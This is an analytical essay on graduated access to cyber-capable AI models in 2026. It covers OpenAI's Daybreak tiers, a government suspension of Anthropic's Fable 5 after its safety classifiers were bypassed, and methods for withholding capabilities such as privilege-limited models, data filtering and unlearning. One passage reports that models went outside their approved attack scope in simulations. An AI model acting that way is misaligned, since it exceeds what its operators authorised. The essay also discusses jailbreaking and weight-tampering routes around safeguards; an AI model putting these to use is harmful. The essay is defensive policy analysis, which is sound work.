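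In April, a week after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to decide access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code.

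The scheme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. An organisation describes its security work and the systems it expects to use, and OpenAI decides whether to approve it. After approval, an administrator must still enable access for particular employees or projects, and the user must then turn it on for the request. This follows least privilege more closely than permanent access would, because a defender writing an ordinary email gets the same safeguards as everyone else.

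### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's monitoring systems may block, slow down or reroute a risky request, and if it gets through, the model itself may decline. When a request is rerouted, the user may see a message about a "fallback model". OpenAI's troubleshooting page does not identify that model, so users cannot tell from the page whether it is an older model or how much capability they lose. The December plan suggests that the fallback is at least a weaker model.

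OpenAI divided approved users into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and exploit development. OpenAI's help page listed these arrangements at the end of November:

| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
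| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

(The exception covers Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval.)

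Blue adds much less than its description suggests for work that involves attacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, the Red model built on Sol, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outside monitoring that blocks requests, but Sol's training still makes it refuse. The test did not cover routine defensive work, where Blue may help much more.

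The summer's restricted models differed from the public ones mainly in what they would agree to do. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, OpenAI reported 85.6% for the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test but did worse at finding and reporting flaws in another. Someone who jailbroke the public Sol would therefore have got most of the ability OpenAI reserved for vetted users. As with Claude Fable 5, protection depended on how well the refusals and monitoring withstood attack, not on the public model being less capable.

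### The order of 12 June

The US government's intervention began with the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the details were unfinished. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said it had told the government about Fable 5's release several times and met no objection.

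Amazon reported the bypass to officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department.

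The order restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans the order did not mention. A developer can apply a rule about users only if it already knows the relevant facts about them.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Unnamed officials and a person familiar with their thinking gave Axios several reasons. The officials considered the abilities Amazon had reached a threat to national security. They did not see other companies' models as a comparable threat, because none surpassed Mythos's level, and they wanted any model at or above that level to go through the government first. They also thought Anthropic had dismissed the bypass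 when it should have fixed it or paused access. Worries about Chinese access to Mythos contributed too, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

These reasons do not all support the same measure. Worries about China could justify restricting foreigners, although Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries. American criminals can exploit a faulty filter just as easily as foreign criminals can, so a nationality rule would not have solved that problem even if Anthropic had been able to apply it.

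### The Stamos objection

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter against the order, which soon had nearly 150 signatures. The signatories wrote that Amazon's technique only enabled secure code review, and that people could do the same with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that Stamos read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models did not also present. Anthropic reached the same conclusion when it repeated the tests on weaker models.

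This is an argument about outside substitutes. The claim is that, although the bypass worked and the code it produced could help an attacker, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same code from another model that afternoon, so the uplift was close to zero. In the terms of Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff, the suspension blocked every misuse and every legitimate use of Fable 5, but it prevented almost no misuse overall. Legitimate users lost a model that was better than its substitutes at most of their work.

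Kimi K2.7's success is the strongest support for the objection, because the government could not have withdrawn the model from people who had already downloaded it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus are weaker evidence, since their developers run them on their own servers and the government could have restricted them too.

The objection addresses what Amazon demonstrated, but officials may have feared what someone might do next. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5. If someone could widen the bypass enough to release that ability, Kimi would no longer be a substitute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos answered that nobody had done this. He said that only the two Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon did not claim Fable could find all the flaws in the Linux kernel.

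That answer defends Fable 5 well but weakens the letter's claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If only Mythos can build a full attack, no other model can replace it for that purpose. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

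The case against the suspension is strong even without the broader claim. A short pause to find out whether the bypass could go further would have been defensible, but there was evidence almost immediately that it had produced nothing special. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios within a day that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She did not think Anthropic could block such questions without making the model less useful for defence.

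### Twenty customers, then everyone

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. The government seems to have based its decision on who the users were rather than on what the models would do for them, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. It could approve a short list of American organisations but not the general public.

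OpenAI announced a similar limit on the same day. At the administration's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 and that OpenAI named none of them. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but did not want government approval of customers to become the norm.

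Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that officials were deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her point also matters for safety, because nobody outside the negotiations could check whether the 20 customers were the ones who most needed Sol, or whether they protected their accounts better than the customers left out. Applicants to OpenAI's own scheme can at least read its requirements.

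The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Mythos 5's international partners waited longer because the first approval covered only US organisations. By August OpenAI was offering Sol to the public with standard safeguards.

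It is hard to find any harm these limits prevented. The bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the public evidence about Sol includes no attack that a wider release in June would have enabled. A few weeks' delay could have given defenders a small head start, but few defenders could use it because Sol had only about 20 customers.

### Astra: a public model with its attack skills withheld

GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI a stronger reason to give users different levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the company was delaying Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. "Critical" is the level above "High" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and Sol had reached only High. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model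 at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests and fuller access for a small group.

Astra's release resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Verified defenders in the Blue tier can use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals, but they generally get Astra only with the public safeguards. OpenAI has said it is working to give Blue users fuller access to Astra, but it requires Red approval for the newer GPT-6.2 versions as well. As OpenAI's models improve, approved individuals can keep all the access they had and still fall further behind its best models.

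On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, for selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about 20. Twenty refusals are weak evidence that Astra with Blue access would always refuse such requests. A model that complied with one in ten would still refuse 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and an attacker would disguise the requests.

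GPT-6 Cyber also differs from the earlier restricted models because it is more skilled than the public model, Astra, as well as less likely to refuse. It scored 40.3% on a test of attacking websites, compared with 32% for Astra. According to OpenAI, it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Someone who jailbreaks Astra would therefore still have less capability than the vetted customers. In OpenAI's research on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws, while the older Sol built them for 166 with the same testing system. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

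Checking who the user is does not keep such a model within its permitted scope. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside that scope in AISI's simulations, and no identity check on the testers would have stopped it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber stayed within the approved scope 94.49% of the time, which means it went outside in about one test in 18. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within it 99.93% of the time. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of a real break-in by its agents that summer, and the model may behave worse in situations unlike those in its training.

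### Wrong approvals and stolen accounts

An identity check establishes who somebody is, but not what they intend or whether someone else will later use their account. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual users to keep at least one physical security key with a login credential that can't be copied to another device. A passkey on a phone does not count. Users who lose their last qualifying key can lose their approval and have to repeat the identity check.

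The need for such rules grows with the number of users. Suppose 5,000 people have approval and attackers steal 1% of their accounts each year (both figures are invented). That would be 50 stolen accounts a year, or 5 if the physical keys stopped nine thefts in ten. The harm from each stolen account depends on how quickly OpenAI notices, which is why the company also monitors use and restricts customers' ability to keep their data private from it. The keys would not stop a dishonest employee, or malicious software on a computer where the user has already logged in.

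A single approval for an organisation can cover many employees and automated programs, so OpenAI requires the organisation's administrators to choose who gets access and forbids them to pass that access on to customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests from software only if they come from network addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole an access key would therefore also need to send requests from one of those addresses.

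The verification system has failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It has not explained in its help pages whether the fault let in people who should have been rejected. Anyone wrongly admitted would have had little reason to report it. Wrongly rejected applicants do complain, but support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so those errors are harder to correct.

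### Who is left out, and what would show that it works

Individuals cannot apply for Red, however skilled they are, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI does not accept applicants under 18. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software may therefore not get the same help with exploits as a large company's security team. The June restrictions excluded people for even less relevant reasons, such as the nationality of an engineer at an American company.

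*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Those attackers do not have to apply for access. The researchers' complaint is reasonable for exploit work, where Blue made almost no difference in OpenAI's August test. The disadvantage is smaller for people who only need their software repaired. OpenAI now uses some of its own computing power to find and fix flaws in open-source projects for free.

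It is not yet known whether the tiers have reduced misuse. OpenAI's August announcement shows that Red access greatly reduces refusals, which helps defenders but doesn't measure safety. In November the company said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including from groups trying to distil its models. The rise could mean that the tiers are frustrating attackers, that more people are attacking, or that OpenAI has become better at noticing attempts. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know what share of approved accounts OpenAI has closed for abuse, how that compares with ordinary accounts, and whether the people it turned away carried out their attacks with another model.

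## Capability limits built into the model itself

Checking users and filtering their requests do not change what a model can do. For example, anyone who gets past Claude Fable 5's classifiers gets access to the hacking skill of Claude Mythos 5. A limit inside the model could still hold after a filter failed. Developers can try to build one by making part of the model unavailable for a given request, or by never teaching the model the dangerous skill.

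### Privilege as reachable computation

In computer security, least privilege applies to files and tools. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model's internal computations, defining privilege as the computations a request can reach while the model processes it. Lowering privilege makes some computations impossible for that request, and raising it restores them, without changing the stored weights. A small reasoning budget, by contrast, gives the model less time but leaves every computation within reach.

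The design has three components. A monitor collects information about the request, such as its text or the user's role. An allocator uses this information to choose a privilege level, and an enforcer restricts the model to the calculations available at that level. In a hospital, the allocator might assign a low level to a receptionist's question about appointments and a higher one to a pharmacist's question about drug interactions.

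The allocator should use as little privilege as it can while keeping the answers good enough:

- Minimise the average of g(x)
- Subject to: the average of r(x, y) is at least u₀

Here g(x) is the privilege level for request x, r(x, y) scores the model's answer y from 0 to 1, and u₀ is the required average score. Suppose 80 of 100 requests need only level 1 and the other 20 need level 10. A single setting must be 10 to answer them all, whereas an allocator that identifies the hard requests averages 2.8. If the required score is only 0.8, the policy with the lowest average privilege gives every request level 1 and lets the hard ones fail.

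The formula does not account for harm, so a dangerous fact that the model recalls easily needs little privilege, while a cancer researcher's difficult question needs a lot. To make the system safer, a developer would have to add rules about which users and subjects may have high privilege. The allocator would then have the same trouble as Fable 5's classifiers in distinguishing a vaccine developer from a weapon maker.

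### How a matrix becomes adjustable

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A. This product is a sum of simple parts, each made from one column of B and one row of A. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g parts:

W(g) = B_g A_g = (column 1 of B × row 1 of A) + … + (column g of B × row g of A)

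Each level contains all the parts of the level below it, so a higher level can always reproduce what a lower one does.

Take a layer that receives two numbers and produces two numbers, with a matrix made of two parts:

- Part 1: column (1, 1) × row (2, 2) = [[2, 2], [2, 2]]
- Part 2: column (1, −1) × row (1, −1) = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]
- Full matrix: W(2) = part 1 + part 2 = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]

| Input | Output with both parts (g = 2) | Output with part 1 only (g = 1) |
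|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

With only part 1, the layer's two outputs are always equal. The layer can no longer distinguish the first two inputs, so any later calculation that depended on the difference fails. Its output for the third input is unchanged. A real model's matrices have hundreds or thousands of parts, but removing some of them likewise affects some requests and not others.

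Cutting parts from an ordinary model ruins it, because it learned to use all of them together. Rauba and colleagues therefore trained the model further. At every training step, they ran it at full privilege and at one randomly chosen lower level, which taught it to put the most useful calculations in the first parts. Performance then declined gradually as they lowered the privilege level.

### What small models lost at low privilege

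The researchers trained three small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on true-or-false puzzles about whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string of letters was longer than another, and whether a string contained "aba". At full privilege, all three models scored at least 99% on every task. The table shows their accuracy with one sixteenth of the parts.

| Model | Balanced brackets | Longer string | Contains "aba" |
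|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 92% | 71% | 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 87% | 96% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 96% | 97% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so Qwen lost more than half of its advantage over chance at comparing lengths. Llama lost almost nothing on any task. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to how capable the model still is, and the researchers call it only a proxy. Within each task, performance fell more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which makes it worthwhile to set the level for each request.

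One allocator started each request at the lowest level and raised the level whenever the model was unsure of its answer. On the "aba" task, it used an average of 178 of the 896 parts available in each Qwen matrix and got 90% of the answers right. The best fixed level used 299 parts and got 93% right, so part of the allocator's saving came from accepting more errors.

An allocator that grants more privilege when the model is uncertain reduces the privilege used overall, but it does not stop an attacker, because it also grants more when the model is uncertain how to answer a harmful request.

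### Switching off chemistry

In the experiments most relevant to misuse, Rauba and colleagues tried to suppress a model's ability in one subject and keep the rest. They adjusted matrices throughout Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested the models on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most cuts to a single matrix had little effect, but a few mainly damaged performance in one subject.

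A search program then looked for combinations of up to nine such cuts in Qwen that lowered the score in the target subject. It heavily penalised any combination that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point. It found some that suppressed chemistry alone and others that suppressed chemistry and biology together. The researchers say in one passage that the other subjects were undamaged and in another that the collateral damage was "limited".

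This is decent evidence that some knowledge is stored in identifiable parts of a model, at least a very small one. But all of chemistry is far too broad a target for a safety measure, since it includes what a pharmacist needs to know. Nobody has shown that the method can separate the chemistry used for weapons from that used for medicines.

They also checked whether low privilege removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon. At high privilege, the model stopped giving useful answers, but a simple detector that read its internal numbers could still recover the right one. At low privilege, the detector did barely better than chance, because the model had lost the calculation that a refusal leaves in place. The model could also no longer solve the puzzles when asked normally, so the test shows that the ability was removed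 but not that it was removed selectively.

Rauba and colleagues do not present the method as a safety solution. They argue that repeated requests cannot recover a suppressed skill unless the allocator raises the privilege level, but concede that adapted prompts or further training might. A skill may be spread over many layers, so cutting one layer may not remove it. They also warn that an operator could use secret privilege levels to censor or discriminate, and they recommend transparency about them. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research raised a similar concern.

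The limit is reversible, so its effectiveness depends on who controls g. The limit could work for a hosted model, because users cannot set g themselves, but someone who downloaded or stole the model could set g to its maximum.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A model cannot output information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives by training models from scratch on text with dual-use biology removed. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models because users can undo most other safeguards on them.

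Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for a list of specialised terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92%, go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checks the rest and removes those that seem dangerous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

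The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

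The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

The attack was still modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless test material, including the documents used for the attack, cost more than $200,000 to make. Making dangerous material would require rarer expertise, which a state with its own specialists might already have.

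### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as ordinary ones.

This matters most for agents that can search the web. The researchers argue that the model gives limited extra help there, because a person could do the same search without it. That is true of a single fact, but less true of a long project, where the model could also combine sources and explain why an experiment failed. Adding a defence after training made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text. But an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text still defeated every combination of defences.

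The same weakness could help legitimate users of a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge. A vetted vaccine researcher would then get the missing facts when needed, and the model would never contain them. The model would still have less training in the subject than one trained on the full literature, so the researcher might get worse advice.

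Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. If they are right, filtering can support the claim that deploying less capability reduces misuse, but does little to support the claim that it reduces failures caused by a model's own bad tendencies.

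### How well developers' own filters work

By 2025, several large developers had said that they filtered dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured success.

Anthropic then published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. An unofficial summary gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the ordinary model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter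 removed 2.9 of those points. The experiment shows that filtering can have a measurable effect with little loss of useful ability, but it is much weaker evidence about models that are good at the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and found that filtering worked better as the models grew, although larger models might have been expected to piece together whatever the filter missed. For the largest, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 7,000 times as much computation as it did without filtering.

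Rathi and Radford also made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long history of a city contains one paragraph on the treatment of cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole text, while a token filter can remove only the medical words. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, and harmed other abilities less. They add that developers could still train the filtered models to behave properly when asked about medicine. This eases the worry that a model without medical knowledge cannot learn what to refuse.

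### Claude Opus 5: no cybersecurity training

Anthropic tried a looser version of this approach on a commercial model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says the company intentionally avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It does not claim that Anthropic removed all text about hacking from the training data, so the data probably still included a good deal of it.

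Its hacking ability improved greatly anyway. The table gives results with safeguards off. Claude Sonnet 5 is a cheaper, less capable model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cybersecurity. CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 31% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
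| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: working exploit | not given | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any memory crash | not given | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | not given | 0 | 4 | 13 |

(The Opus 5 system card gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8's crashes, but an earlier card gave 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of targets on which the model failed.)

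Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the most informative pair to compare, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate in the Firefox test rose sixfold and the number of complete ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability, which it had already said were probably the source of Sonnet 5's cyber skill.

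Opus 5 was still clearly worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, although it found flaws almost as often. A lack of practice at building exploits may explain the gap, but this comparison cannot prove it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or training methods, any of which could matter. A difference in general ability is a less likely explanation. The article reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on one broad index, while Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, scored 60 with its fallback on.

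The gap mostly disappeared in long network attacks. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for Mythos 5. On the harder network with basic defences, it got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

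Anthropic did not consider the missing training a sufficient safeguard. It gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber classifiers as Fable 5, with a fallback to Opus 4.8. These classifiers allow searches for flaws in source code but block them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look because they rarely have the source. Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5's weaker exploit skill may have let Anthropic relax the filters, but it could not replace them.

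### Removing a skill after training

Retraining a large model to remove one subject is expensive, so developers would often prefer to take a skill out of a finished model. Researchers call this unlearning. Skills removed in this way have often been recoverable with a little further training, sometimes even on harmless text. The main alternatives differ in who can bring a skill back, and how:

| Method | How the developer restores the skill for a trusted user | How an attacker might recover it |
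|---|---|---|
| Filter or fallback | Switches the filter off | Jailbreaks the model or steals its weights |
| Least-privilege model | Raises the privilege level | Misleads the allocator or steals the weights |
| Unlearning | Keeps a copy of the original model | Trains the model a little more |
| Training-data filtering | Supplies the missing documents | Supplies the documents or trains the model much more |

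Data filtering is the only method here that still offers much protection once an attacker has the weights, so it suits open-weight models best. It is also the hardest to correct. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter in August because the knowledge was still in the model. If Anthropic had left that knowledge out of training, researchers with a legitimate need would have had to wait for a new model or make do with documents in the prompt.

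Adjustable privilege would therefore be more useful for a hosted model, if the method ever works on large models and narrow subjects. Unlearning may still be useful as an extra safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining data filtering with a method applied after training.

### Can a dangerous skill be separated from general ability?

Separation works best when a skill depends on facts that a model cannot easily infer. Details of a particular pathogen appear in relatively few documents, and a model not trained on them needs another source. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford mostly concern this kind of knowledge.

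Building an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing what will happen, testing the guess, and continuing after many failures. A good programmer does the same when fixing a bug, and Anthropic trains its models to be good programmers. Removing every ability that helps an attacker would leave a model few people would want for programming.

Even so, the Opus 5 results suggest that the separation can be partial. Compared with Mythos 5, Opus 5 was 41% less likely to produce a working Firefox exploit but less than 1% less likely to find a memory crash in the OSS-Fuzz test. If the missing practice caused this difference, Anthropic withheld a good deal of the skill that attackers need most and very little of what defenders need most. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces Firefox exploits by 90%, but only when the classifier catches the request, while a weakness in the model itself also affects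 requests that the classifier misses.

In biology, dangerous capabilities may be harder to separate from useful ones than the data-filtering experiments suggest. Mythos 5 could predict by reasoning alone whether viral shells would assemble. A model that reasons this well could compensate for some missing facts, particularly if it can search the scientific literature. Tests of recall cannot detect this, so researchers would need to give filtered and unfiltered models the same long research task, with the same access to harmless literature, and compare how far each got.

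Separability also matters to whether limiting capability reduces failures, because filters on dangerous requests can miss the damage an agent does during ordinary work. An agent that lacked the necessary skill could not do that damage, but neither Rauba and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues tested this.

General progress may also reduce any separation a developer achieves. Opus 5 had no deliberate cybersecurity training, but it reached 70% of the milestones on ExploitBench, one of the main hacking tests, compared with 69% for Claude Mythos Preview. It did so 108 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although it was still behind in the Firefox test.

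## Unreleased models in 2026: capability overhang and risk inside the laboratory

A developer that holds one model back usually goes on training better ones, as Anthropic did after Claude Mythos Preview. The strongest argument against graduated capability is that people and institutions then adapt to weak models while laboratories have strong ones. They face a large jump when the developer releases a strong model, somebody steals it or a rival builds its equal.

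Critics also object that limits on public access do not affect the models that AI companies use internally. Several incidents in 2026 began inside these companies.

### Small steps or one jump

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger models "iterative deployment". In 2023 it argued that a gradual transition gives citizens and governments time to see what AI can do, adjust the economy and write rules while mistakes still do fairly little harm. For example, a bank that faces slightly better phishing emails every three months can revise its checks each time, but if a year's improvement arrives at once, its checks will be a year out of date.

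The argument depends on how harm grows with the size of a jump in capability. In this invented example, a developer can release four units of new capability one at a time or all at once, and people adapt fully between releases. The table shows the total harm if the harm from each jump is proportional to its size, and if it grows with the square of its size.

| Path | Proportional harm | Squared harm |
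|---|---|---|
| Four steps of one unit | 4 | 4 |
| One jump of four units | 4 | 16 |
| One jump, after defenders have prepared for half of it | 2 | 4 |

If harm is proportional to the size of each jump in capability, gradual release has no advantage, and a delay is better if defenders use it well. If harm grows with the square of the jump, a single jump does four times as much harm as reaching the same capability in four equal steps, and defenders must prepare for half of the jump just to match gradual release. Small steps also lose their advantage if people cannot adapt between them, because four quick steps then amount to one jump.

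### The exchange between Christiano and Conjecture

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the overhang argument to defend work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He wrote that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

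*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, quoted this passage and rejected it. Conjecture saw no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. Conjecture said that a small circle of people knew the method for years and that laboratories began training models to use it only after it became widely known, so the overhang had given people more time. It added that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which model, so each advance is a gamble. It also wanted a higher standard of proof for arguments that favour faster progress, because money and prestige already encourage people to find them.

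If capability grows at a steady exponential rate, doubling every year, a discovery that puts the field six months ahead makes every later milestone arrive six months early. Conjecture illustrated its case with an exponential curve on which a small early gain brings catastrophe much closer. That larger effect occurs only if the early gain attracts extra investment or speeds up research itself, which is more plausible now that AI does some of the research.

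Christiano's argument also implies that some of the time lost now is regained later. Suppose closing an overhang brings progress forward by 12 months, but slower progress afterwards gives back 4 months. Society then loses nothing overall if each later month is as valuable as three months now. That could be true, since safety researchers learn more from studying dangerous systems than from imagining them, but the 12 and 4 months are guesses.

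The two sides were arguing about research methods, not about whether to release a finished model. Conjecture's first point is a weaker argument against release, because the developer has already discovered much of what the model can do. The point about incentives applies just as well to release, since developers earn money from it.

### When delay helps and when it hurts

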